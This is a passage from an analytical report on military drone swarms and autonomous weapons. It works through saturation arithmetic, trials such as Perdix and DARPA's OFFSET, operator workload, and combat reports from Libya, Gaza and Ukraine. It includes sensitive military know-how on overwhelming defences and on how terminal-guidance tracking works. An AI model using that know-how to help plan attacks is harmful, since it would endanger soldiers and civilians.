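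Saturation also conflicts with the most useful kind of reassignment, which uses the result of each attack to direct the next. That requires the drones to attack one after another, so the defenders can engage them one at a time. In this example, only 8 of the 40 drones would survive to attack, and they would hit 2.4 targets on average. If all 40 arrived together, with two assigned to each target, 32 would survive and hit about 8.5.

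Sending two waves of 20 is a compromise. Without defenders, checking the results once between waves raises the average to about 11.5 hits, which achieves most of the gain from perfect reassignment. Against these defenders, 12 drones from each wave survive and make about 7.2 hits in total, fewer than if all 40 were sent together.

A swarm could instead arrive together, detect which drones were missing and reassign the targets before attacking. This behaviour most clearly separates a swarm from a salvo. In the example it raises the expected number of hits by less than 0.1, because two unreliable drones are nearly as useful on one target as on separate targets. The gain rises to about 0.6 hits when each drone is 90 per cent reliable.

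Defenders can also run out of ammunition, even when the drones don't arrive together. Tollast writes for RUSI that dozens of drones at once would quickly use up the ammunition of Arena, a Russian system that shoots down weapons approaching a tank. Drones arriving a few minutes apart would do the same unless the crew had time to reload.

The saturation model implies that a larger share of drones gets through as a salvo grows. Tollast reports evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, and blames the lack of software that would let one team direct them. Geography probably contributes, because 500 drones spread over a country may reach each defended city in small groups. Better planning software could reduce some of this inefficiency even if the drones don't communicate with each other.

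### What war games assume

War games raise the same issue on a larger scale. Players decide where to send their drones, but an umpire or a computer model usually determines how many get through, based on assumptions about how many drones the defenders can engage and how often they succeed.

Changes in these assumptions can make saturation look decisive or pointless in a war game. In the example above, if 40 drones arrive together and the defenders can engage only ten, 32 get through. If the defenders can engage 30, 16 get through. If they can engage all 40, perhaps with a microwave weapon that covers a wide area, 8 get through, the same as when the drones arrive singly.

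*Swarms over the Strait*, a 2024 CNAS study by Pettyjohn and two colleagues, examined the use of drones in a war over Taiwan and advised the United States to buy a mix of costly and cheap ones. American and Chinese drone programmes have changed a great deal since, so its account of the two forces is out of date, but the geography is the same. The strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and an FPV drone flies about 20 km. Small drones could matter a great deal on a landing beach, but an attacker would need ships, larger aircraft or longer-range drones to get them across. A war game that leaves out those carriers, or assumes they all survive, will overstate what a swarm can do.

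### The trials before 2020

Trials can replace some of these assumptions with observations. The table lists the main trials, the number of craft in each and what their software decided. Accounts of these trials report no hostile jamming.

| Trial | Craft | What the software decided | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2006 | A small number | Little; a ground computer supplied the data | Partly cooperative scanning |
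| Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 aircraft | How to follow a leader | All 50 in the air under two operators |
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 aircraft | How to carry out a manoeuvre that an operator chose | Survived release from fighter jets and flew in formation |
| OFFSET, Northrop Grumman team, 2021 | 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots | Routes, and which robot took which task | About 600 markers found in 20 minutes, in a run with 100 robots |
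| OFFSET, Raytheon team, 2021 | 130 real and 30 simulated craft | Routes, and which craft took which task | Operator overloaded in 3.2% of measurements, mostly with fewer craft |
| Auterion, Munich, 2025 | 10 aircraft | Timing and the division of targets | Two tank models hit together |
| Auterion, Florida, 2026 | 3 aircraft | Attacks on separate targets | Three targets hit together |

MIT's indoor test system RAVEN, which its developers described in 2008, handled ten vehicles and needed sensors fitted around the laboratory. Its drones had too little onboard computing power to make many decisions.

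By August 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School in California could fly 50 fixed-wing drones outdoors. According to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015), they flew in two groups of 25, exchanged information by radio and performed basic leader-following manoeuvres. The school's previous record, set five weeks earlier, was 30. Timothy Chung, who ran the project, compared defending against so many drones to playing tennis against a class of ten-year-olds. The difficulty he describes comes from the number of drones and would exist even if they did not communicate.

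The Perdix trial came closer to a swarm. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. Each weighed 290 grams, had a wingspan of about 30 cm and could fly for a little over 20 minutes. The US Department of Defense said the group had no leader and had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning that it adjusted when drones joined or left.

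The operators still chose what the group did. The *Perdix Fact Sheet*, from the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which ran the project, compares them to a sports coach who calls a "play", such as watching a field. The drones worked out how to carry out the play but could not switch to another, which made them predictable. The project shows that a group can coordinate without a leader drone while people keep control of the mission.

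The test of 103 micro drones showed more about their hardware than their coordination. It confirmed that they could survive release at Mach 0.6 and −10 °C. Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs* describes a released video in which the drones flew patterns including a straight line, a horseshoe and a circle. A pre-programmed light show can draw all three, so the video doesn't distinguish a swarm from a synchronised plan. Removing ten drones without warning and recording how quickly the others filled the gaps would have tested coordination better.

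In China, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced in 2017 that it had flown a larger group of 119 fixed-wing drones, and one of its institutes tested a truck with 48 launch tubes in 2020. The truck addressed the problem of getting many drones into the air quickly from one place. But neither the number of drones nor the launch speed shows whether the drones shared tasks, and videos of them in formation raise the same doubt as the Perdix footage.

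### OFFSET and its robots

The most informative trials came from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which DARPA began in 2017 with Chung as its manager. The program aimed to let infantry units use swarms of 250 or more drones in cities (Steinquest, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, 2021). Two teams, one led by Northrop Grumman and the other by Raytheon, built competing systems. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), they fielded more than 300 machines between them at the final experiment in November 2021.

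The site was a mock town at Fort Campbell, about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings. The robots had to find people, bombs and information, all represented by printed markers that resemble the square codes on tickets. Some markers had a Bluetooth transmitter that could disable a robot that came too close. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), by the Northrop Grumman team, reports that one run with 100 robots found about 600 of the 1,901 markers in 20 minutes. That is a good result for covering an area, but it is little evidence of how well the robots would find soldiers under trees, because the markers were designed to be easy for a camera to read.

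In its largest run, one operator directed 174 robots, more than half of them ground robots. The operator drew areas and routes on a screen, and the software turned these into tasks for individual robots. In one mission, the operator deployed every available robot with nine such commands.

The robots were much worse at acting on what they found. Location errors and faulty sensors kept the ground robots from entering buildings, so the team mostly stayed in the mission's scouting phase. When a robot failed, others had to take over its tasks, and sometimes the commander had to rethink the plan. Taranta and colleagues attribute most failed tasks to individual robots that could not determine their location or find a way through the town. They also report that robots sometimes sat idle because the operator had no useful new work to assign. This fits the calculation above, in which reassigning tasks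 does little to make up for unreliable machines.

Buildings alone interfered with the robots' communications. The Northrop Grumman team's early Wi-Fi network had large dead zones among the concrete buildings, so the team switched to a network in which robots could pass messages directly to one another. The standard messaging software could not handle more than a few tens of robots on the new network, and the team had to replace it with its own. Raytheon's robots communicated through a mobile-phone base station and lost contact without a clear line of sight to it. Two neighbouring robots could not warn each other of a collision unless both were connected to the station.

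Both systems largely used group control, by the definitions used for drones in Ukraine. Raytheon's robots got their tasks from a central computer. Northrop Grumman's robots could bid for tasks, but its operator could not command the group if one central program failed. A partner company, Heron Systems, demonstrated a more distributed method at another site. Its software let robots take on tasks while out of contact with the operator, as long as they could reach other robots.

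Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describes how Raytheon's vehicles could block one another even as they left a small launch area. Satellite navigation errors made this worse, since drones need more space between them when their positions are uncertain. Brown's team adjusted the spacing and other limits in simulation, then recorded how often and for how long real vehicles blocked one another. Drones that spend ten minutes clearing congestion after take-off may have used half their battery power before they reach a target.

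### Fewer people per drone

The strongest argument for swarms is that they need fewer people per drone. Chung gave this as a reason for the 2015 trial. With one operator per aircraft, the trial would have needed 50 operators, but his team used two.

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can manage with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

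Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to give it new instructions. If a drone can fly alone for 55 seconds and then needs 5 seconds of attention, one person can manage 60 ÷ 5 = 12 drones. Earlier experiments cited by Taranta and colleagues found limits of eight to twelve robots. If one person managed 174 robots individually, at 5 seconds each, every robot would have to work alone for more than 14 minutes.

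OFFSET's operators got past this limit by giving one instruction to a whole group. But that works only while the robots can do the task without help. If the drones in a group all get stuck in different places, an operator has to deal with each one separately again.

Raytheon's team tried to measure the strain on the operator. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes emphatically that one person can. The team's system estimated workload from the operator's heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and surroundings, and classed the operator as overloaded in only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates.

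This is encouraging, but the measurements were made under more favorable conditions than that figure suggests. Both operators had helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years. Their virtual-reality headsets left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated the visual workload, probably a large part of this job, from a model of a different task. The noise meter also kept failing. On one rainy day the team worked in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. The main outdoor shifts had between 81 and 93 real vehicles. In the largest run, with 140 real ones, the two operators shared command and nobody recorded workload data. The study shows that an expert can supervise about a hundred vehicles, most of them real, without constant strain, but it didn't test whether a newly trained soldier could do so under fire.

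A swarm with "one operator" still needs other people to run it. The Northrop Grumman team had a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitored the condition of the robots and network, and an officer who ran the launch area. Eight or nine others handled and recovered the robots and watched for safety problems, and a specialist from the network's supplier also helped. That made 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about 12 or 13 robots per person. The team brought 274 robots to keep 174 running.

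Some of those people were there only because it was an experiment on an American base. Others did jobs that any army would need to fill. People changed the small quadcopters' batteries by hand every 10 to 20 minutes. Technicians repaired damaged sensors and motors, updated software and calibrated flight controllers. Supposedly identical robots also behaved differently from one another.

Tollast writes that each Ukrainian operator also depends on drivers and on specialists in communications, electronic warfare, engineering and bomb assembly. He says Ukraine trained 5,000 people in the previous year, which he calls a small number. Pilots can need months to become highly proficient, so software that cut the number of pilots needed would free some of the people who take longest to replace.

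Having one pilot fly several drones reduces total work by less than it reduces pilot time, because the crew still has to prepare each drone. Suppose, for illustration, that each drone needs 20 minutes of preparation by the crew and 15 minutes of a pilot's time in flight. Ten separately piloted drones take 350 minutes of work. If one pilot flies all ten together, pilot time falls from 150 minutes to 15, but total work falls only to 215 minutes, still more than half the original amount.

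Automating launch and recovery could help with the rest. At OFFSET's final experiment, the firm Sentien Robotics showed a trailer that could launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones by itself. It had two landing pads, so Taranta and colleagues judged it better for keeping a few drones constantly in the air than for launching many at once. Tollast mentions an American demonstration in which a ground robot launched 20 mine-clearing drones. Such machines may save more labour than better coordination would, though a swarm would make it easier to use all the drones they launch.

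The need for human approval also limits how far a swarm can reduce the number of pilots. If 40 drones reach their targets within one minute and one operator must approve each attack as it happens, the operator has 1.5 seconds per drone. The operator therefore has to approve targets earlier, approve them in groups or let the software choose. Early approval works well against a parked vehicle, unless a civilian then steps in front of it. Whether a swarm can use fewer pilots and still leave judgment about targets to people depends on how much time the drones have between finding a target and hitting it.

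### Tests since 2025

Newer trials have used armed drones and much smaller groups. Near Munich in December 2025, the software company Auterion showed government customers a group of eight FPV drones and two fixed-wing drones from three manufacturers. Auterion (2025) called it the first time such a mixed group had struck together, with the fixed-wing drones doing reconnaissance and longer-range strikes while the FPV drones attacked at low altitude.

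In Auterion's test, people made the most important decision by setting the target, and the company's Nemyx software handled the timing and divided the targets among the drones (Biggs, 2025, *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions*). Militarnyi's *Nemyx System Tested in Germany* reports that the drones hit two tank models at the same time. Because the drones coordinated in flight, the test showed more than a salvo would have.

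But a single success is weak evidence that the drones are reliable. If four FPV drones attacked each tank model and each drone had only a 30 per cent chance of hitting, both models would still be hit in about 58 per cent of attempts. The test's clearest achievement was getting drones from different makers to work together, which matters to armies that buy from several suppliers.

A later test used no spare drones. On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator sent three armed drones at three separate targets. *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports Auterion's claim that they struck simultaneously. If each drone had a 30 per cent chance of hitting its target, all three would hit less than 3 per cent of the time, so these drones were probably far more reliable on that range. But the range was a controlled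 site, and the account came from Auterion, which sells the software.

Auterion has flown larger groups, though still far smaller than OFFSET's. Its founder, Lorenz Meier, told the defence publisher Janes that the software had controlled at least 20 drones together in demonstrations and could support hundreds. Rouzovan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* describes a picture from a US Army exercise in the Pacific, in which an operator marks four vehicles for the drones, which then attack independently. This gives the operator time to choose the targets, but controlling hundreds of drones remains a design goal.

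Jamming got more attention in 2026. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme, which was linked to the Florida test, scheduled a trial called the Crucible for 22–26 June. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that the organisers wanted swarms that could navigate and communicate without GPS and under electronic attack, a condition missing from the earlier trials. Lockheed Martin says that its swarm software took part and delivered both offensive and defensive capabilities, but this description doesn't specify how many flights succeeded. To judge the links between drones, an army would need to know how many messages got through at different distances from a jammer, and what the drones did when no messages got through.

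In November the US Army went further, combining coordinated drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles in a live-fire demonstration as it considered options for future formations (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). Drones can coordinate strikes either by following a timetable or by acting as a swarm, and we can't tell from the word "swarms" in the headline which method the army used.

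The Pentagon has tested ordinary drones on a much larger scale. Its Drone Dominance Program runs competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly one-way attack drones from competing firms. After the first, in early 2026, it planned to order 30,000 drones for about $150 million, according to DefenseScoop, or roughly $5,000 each. The second involved 1,858 sorties by 23 models. Officials said all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in the first Gauntlet had managed 10 km (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The figures are not directly comparable, because a model can reach 15 km even if some of its flights fail, but they still suggest a large improvement in a few months. Such an improvement would raise the 30 per cent in the calculation. The department planned to buy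 about 60,000 more drones.

A swarm trial on that scale could measure how many hits coordination adds. The army would fly the same drones at the same 20 targets many times, sometimes with a fixed plan and sometimes with reassignment, and jam them in both cases. If the true average were 10.2 hits with a fixed plan and 12 with reassignment, the army would need about 32 attacks with each method, or some 2,600 sorties in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is only about 40 per cent more flying than in the second Gauntlet.

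## What combat reports show about swarms and self-guiding drones

The people who ran the trials could record what each drone did, but nobody was shooting at the drones or, in most cases, jamming them. In combat, drones are shot at and jammed, but what each one did is harder to establish. A witness on the ground can count drones and see where they explode, but can't tell whether the drone or a pilot chose the target, or whether somebody entered the coordinates in advance. The people who do know often have a product to sell or an operation to hide. The table gives the most plausible reading of each reported case.

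| Case | Drones reported | What the software reportedly decided | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | No number | Possibly whom to attack | Perhaps autonomous drones |
| Gaza, May 2021 | No number | How to share out a search | Group control or a small swarm |
| Swarmer's software, Ukraine, from April 2024 | 3–8 at a time | Routes, and when each drone attacks | Group control, with some features of a swarm |
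| Chasiv Yar, mid-2024 | 10 | What to attack | Autonomous drones |
| V2U, Ukraine, from May 2025 | 2–7 together | What to attack, and possibly how to fly as a group | Autonomous drones, possibly a small swarm |
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | 117 | How to finish after a lost signal | Piloted drones on a synchronised plan |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | About 6 | What to hit at a chosen site | Between terminal guidance and full autonomy |
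| Cargo flights, Ukraine, autumn 2026 | Not stated | Routes and spacing | Group control |
| Kyiv, 2 December 2026 | 29 or 35 | Probably what to hit | A salvo of self-guiding drones |

### Libya and Gaza

In the spring of 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, armed by Turkey, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops and their convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel added that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

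The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do and said it was present in the battle, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 in Libya had chosen a target unaided or killed anybody. It gave no number of drones and did not describe them as cooperating. The New York Post went further, telling readers that a rogue drone had hunted down a human being without instructions.

STM's chief executive then denied that the drone could attack without an operator's command, although the company had advertised autonomous attack. Either statement could help the company, by attracting customers or avoiding trouble, so neither settles the matter. Wreckage alone would not settle it either, because the same drone can fly with or without a pilot.

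The drones Israel used over Gaza in May 2021 look more like a swarm. David Hambling reported in New Scientist the following month that Israeli forces had used the world's first AI-guided combat swarm. According to the Israeli press, a paratroop support company had flown more than 30 missions with groups of drones, mostly to find hidden rocket launchers for other weapons to hit.

Nobody published how many drones were in a group. The Israeli army was practically the only source, and military censors review what Israeli journalists publish about such operations, so the accounts contain only what the army was willing to reveal. They don't show whether the drones divided the search among themselves, as a small swarm would, or whether software on the ground divided it for them. Either way, the drones mostly searched and soldiers used other weapons to strike, unlike the armed swarms people usually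 picture.

### Swarmer's groups and the test near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine's best-documented drone groups use software from Swarmer. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP in a report carried by Kyiv Post that the company had been deploying early swarm technology in combat since April 2024. He said that either the software brings several drones to an area, where pilots take over and attack by hand, or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes themselves.

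Bringing drones to an area for pilots to take over is group control, but letting the drones carry out the strikes may go a little further. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a typical mission with three drones. One scouted the route, and the other two carried bombs and coordinated with each other when each would drop. Three people ran the mission, which would otherwise have needed nine. If the two bombers really do set the order of attack without the operator, they form a very small swarm, though a person still chooses the target.

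Such missions were rare in 2025. The Cipher Brief's figure for late that year was more than 100 uses, with three to eight drones each. A hundred uses with eight drones each would be 800 flights, about 0.4 per cent of the 200,000 drones Ukraine's forces used up in an average month of 2025. The number of missions has probably grown since, but neither Fink nor the officials AFP interviewed gave a newer figure.

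On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* made a much bolder claim, about a test two years earlier. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who now heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. The magazine's 2021 headline about autonomous attacks in Libya had also used "for the first time", but qualified it with "may have".

*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, used onboard software to search for targets, and attacked without a human decision. Kokhanovskyy called this "Terminator mode". *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) quotes him as saying of the results, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

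fivenewscrypto's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), a blog's repost of an Ars Technica story, reports that there was apparently no video of the attacks. Piloted drones flew over later and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The bodies are weak evidence for that conclusion, because shells, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar throughout that summer. Even if the team was right, two deaths from ten drones would be no better than the results of piloted FPV drones at the time.

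Kokhanovskyy sells drones, though his present company had no part in the test. The Ukrainian government has a reason to keep quiet, because it officially says it does not field weapons that choose and attack targets without a person. A Ukrainian commander quoted by the news site InternetUA said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems. Yet by the summer of 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, had said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. A secret test in 2024 is therefore plausible, but only one man's account supports it.

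Small Wars Journal calls the ten autonomous drones a "small swarm", but nobody has described them as sharing information or dividing up targets. Two of them could therefore have attacked the same soldier while another soldier escaped.

A Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 required plenty of cooperation among operators but almost no autonomy, because people controlled all the machines remotely. The attack used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired on Russian positions, and the surviving ones returned.

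### How terminal guidance works

Most of the autonomy in this war is much more limited. Jamming tends to cut the pilot's link to the drone in the last seconds before impact, so developers focused on software that could steer the drone for those seconds without the pilot.

The pilot flies the drone to the area as usual, finds a target in the video and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores what the marked patch of the picture looks like. In each new picture from the camera, the software finds the patch that matches best and measures how far it is from where the drone is heading. The autopilot then turns the drone to close that gap. This cycle repeats many times a second until impact. It doesn't use the radio, so losing the link no longer ends the attack.

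In its simplest form, the software follows an object that moves or stands out from its background once an operator has locked on to it, without recognising it as a truck or a howitzer. Bondar describes this method on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. It needs little computing power, but the drone can drift on to something else that stands out more. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

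The other difficulty is that distant targets appear small in the camera's picture. If a camera has a 100-degree field of view and its picture is 1,000 pixels wide, a car four metres long takes up about three pixels at 500 metres and about 17 at 100 metres. This may be why a Ukrainian manufacturer complained in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. A narrower lens enlarges the target, but the pilot then sees less of the surroundings.

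### Drones needed per target

The best-known figures on how often attacks succeed come from a 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It reports that autonomous navigation, a term it uses to include the final approach, raised the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that crews could often achieve with one or two drones what had taken eight or nine.

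The two claims are consistent. If each drone has a 12 per cent chance of success, a crew needs on average a little over eight drones for one success. If each has a 75 per cent chance, it needs 1.3. The study's summary also describes strikes as "three to four times more likely to succeed", which is true only if the starting rate is 20 per cent. If the starting rate is 10 per cent, strikes become at least seven times more likely to succeed.

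The starting point matters a great deal for cost. Take an FPV drone at $500 and assume that guidance software adds $300.

| Success rate without guidance | Cost per hit without guidance | Cost per hit with guidance, at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (middle of the CSIS range) | $3,330 | $1,070 |
| 30% (middle of Watling and Reynolds's range) | $1,670 | $1,070 |
| 43% (Jajcay's team, sorties flown) | $1,160 | $1,070 |

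Self-guidance would save almost no money for a crew that already hits as often as Jajcay's did. It would still save pilots' time, and it would work where jamming had kept crews from flying at all.

The 70–80 per cent figures also warrant some caution, because CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom make the software, and did not publish flight logs. It adds that precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. A crew using Jajcay's stricter rule would probably report a lower rate for guided drones too.

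In the same months, the manufacturer who complained about FPV cameras, and who had tested self-guiding drones for almost two years, told reporters that the technology was still "raw" and worked only "mediocrely" on front-line drones. It usually worked on fixed-wing aircraft that flew further, but quadcopters struggled to get within range and to follow moving targets. CSIS, by contrast, reported that drones could now recognise targets at 1 km on average in combat, up from 300 metres. Both accounts could be true if they describe different drones. In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million built that year, so they probably got some of the better equipment.

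Manufacturers' claims need checking against footage when it is available. ZALA Aero, the Russian company that makes the Lancet, reported that the drone had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would suggest very capable guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the Lancet's manoeuvres looked more like those of a drone flown by a person.

### Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U seems to find targets without a person marking them first. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kg for 40–60 km, navigates by comparing the ground with stored data and uses a neural network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people.

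On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert reported six of these drones flying together, with wings in different colours. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were then launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. At that rate they would launch 900 to 1,500 a month, a lot for a test but less than 1 per cent of the number of drones Ukraine's forces alone were using up.

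Bondar gives the fullest account of how groups of V2Us behave. Six or seven drones fly at different heights so that each stays visible to the others, perhaps recognising one another by their painted wings. If air defences shoot one down, the rest scatter and regroup. Bondar infers from footage that the drones coordinate by sight. If so, the V2U would be the closest thing to a swarm in combat, and it would fit Dullerud's idea of drones that watch each other and send no messages. However, drones that each keep a fixed distance from their neighbours would look much the same from the ground, and no source describes one V2U taking over another's target.

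In the most striking incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they came upon a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar does not explain how anyone knew the planned route. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 also still carried mobile-phone modems, through which an operator could have redirected the group. The only drones in which technicians found no modem or other external link were recovered in October and November.

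The later drones are therefore much better evidence of autonomy than the famous incident. A drone with a camera and a computer but no means of receiving orders must either fly to a preprogrammed point or choose its own target, and Ukrainian examiners found software for choosing targets. Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as indiscriminate, but it has published details of the components, which outsiders can check more easily than an account of a flight.

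### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones. Lorries had carried the drones close to the bases, hidden in wooden cabins under roofs that opened by remote control. President Zelensky said the operation had taken a year, six months and nine days, and that each drone had its own pilot. The pilots controlled the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks. According to the SBU, when some drones lost their signal, software guided them along a planned route to a designated target.

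Veselov's denial that the raid was a swarm fits better than Tollast's "swarm-like", because each of the 117 drones had its own pilot. The software was a fallback for single drones, and the people who planned the raid coordinated them. It also helped that the bombers were parked in the open and that nobody expected an attack.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and about ten of those destroyed. That is one aircraft hit for every three drones by the SBU's count and one for every six by the American count, although several drones may have struck the same bomber. Even the lower figure is an exceptional result for small drones. The attack depended on surprise, and Russia can make another one harder by moving or sheltering its aircraft.

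### The verdict of June 2025 and what has changed

The day after the raid, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not arrived. Neither army had used AI or machine-learning drones at scale. Guided drones still needed an operator to identify the target, and both armies had turned to fibre-optic cable because it was simple and available. The institute expected piloted FPV drones to remain dominant for months because they were cheaper and easier to adapt.

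That was a fair account of early June 2025, but terminal guidance has since become common. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed, and in the spring of 2026 they began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, compared with millions of FPV drones.

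The Hornet, from Swift Beat, a company backed by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, is one of them. Axe's article opens with a picture of a Hornet an instant before it hits a Russian van. This is a typical use of guidance, which lets a single drone finish its attack on a vehicle even if the operator has lost contact. Nothing in the picture or the article suggests that Hornets coordinate with each other.

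Axe argues that guidance software largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay, and that middle-strike drones equipped with it may prove decisive. The first claim is well supported for drones that have the software. The evidence for the second comes mainly from strikes that crews chose to film, and the software's effect is hard to separate from that of longer range and larger numbers. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports a Ukrainian officer's view that light mid-range drones, with warheads up to 5 kg, can no longer disrupt logistics as they once did, and that FPV drones and heavier craft have taken over most of that work.

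Russia has moved in the same direction. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now carries basic guidance. The drone initially cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. Guidance equipment is therefore no longer rare, though these figures don't show how often operators used it.

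Swarming has advanced more slowly than self-guidance. CSIS described it in 2025 as limited to small experiments, and Ukrainian officials were still talking of tests in 2026. One likely reason is that guidance helps a crew with its next drone, whereas swarm software is useful only when several suitable drones are flying together. The Institute for the Study of War's assessment has therefore held up fairly well on swarms but poorly on guidance.

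### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In a headline, "AI drone" may mean a drone that uses a camera to find its way, one whose software keeps tracking a target a person chose, or one whose software chooses the target. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), by the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN and the open-source research group Molfar Intelligence Institute, separates these abilities. American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating by comparing the ground with stored pictures in the 1980s. The equivalent unit in a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg, but a computer the size of a credit card can now do the job. Recognising and ranking targets takes a more powerful computer, which is also available in civilian shops.

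*AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July 2026 that Russia was using Molniyas with such software over the city, and that conventional drone detectors might miss them. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, which these drones don't send. Three days later, one of these drones exploded at a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

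Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone guided itself. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They carried small Nvidia computers, one of which was unencrypted, so the investigators could see its stored terrain images and code listing the types of object it was trained to attack. They believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where it selected a target itself, such as the propane tanks.

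If they are right, a person chose the site and software chose the aim point. That level of autonomy falls between terminal guidance and a drone that searches for its own targets. The distinction would have mattered little to the victims, because sending an armed drone to a petrol station in a city puts civilians at risk whichever part of the site it hits. It matters more to lawyers, since whoever programmed the destination still made a decision that a court could examine.

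The evidence is stronger than for Libya or Chasiv Yar because it includes hardware that reporters saw and photographed. But the two wrecks that officials showed them came from other drones, and the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these deaths the first. Bondar had already written in April that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", so the article probably means the first deaths that investigators tied to a particular attack in detail.

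The six drones don't seem to have been a swarm. They came in one of several waves, and Meduza mentions no sign that they divided targets or reacted to one another.

### Group control for cargo

Ukraine's clearest published account of group control in regular use concerns supply flights. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), dated 6 November, describes flights by the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion in a brigade that specialises in uncrewed systems. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite navigation. The operator watches them all on one screen, switches between them with a click and takes manual control of each only in the last minutes.

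The ministry says the number of deliveries doubled within a month. It gives no starting figure, so the rise could be from ten to twenty or from five hundred to a thousand. Nor does it say whether the battalion also received more drones or simply needed more supplies that month. The ministry is trying to expand the technology, so it has a reason to publish the best result. Its claim that the drones are "invulnerable" to electronic warfare is also too strong, because it credits secure communications for this, and a strong enough jammer can disrupt any radio link.

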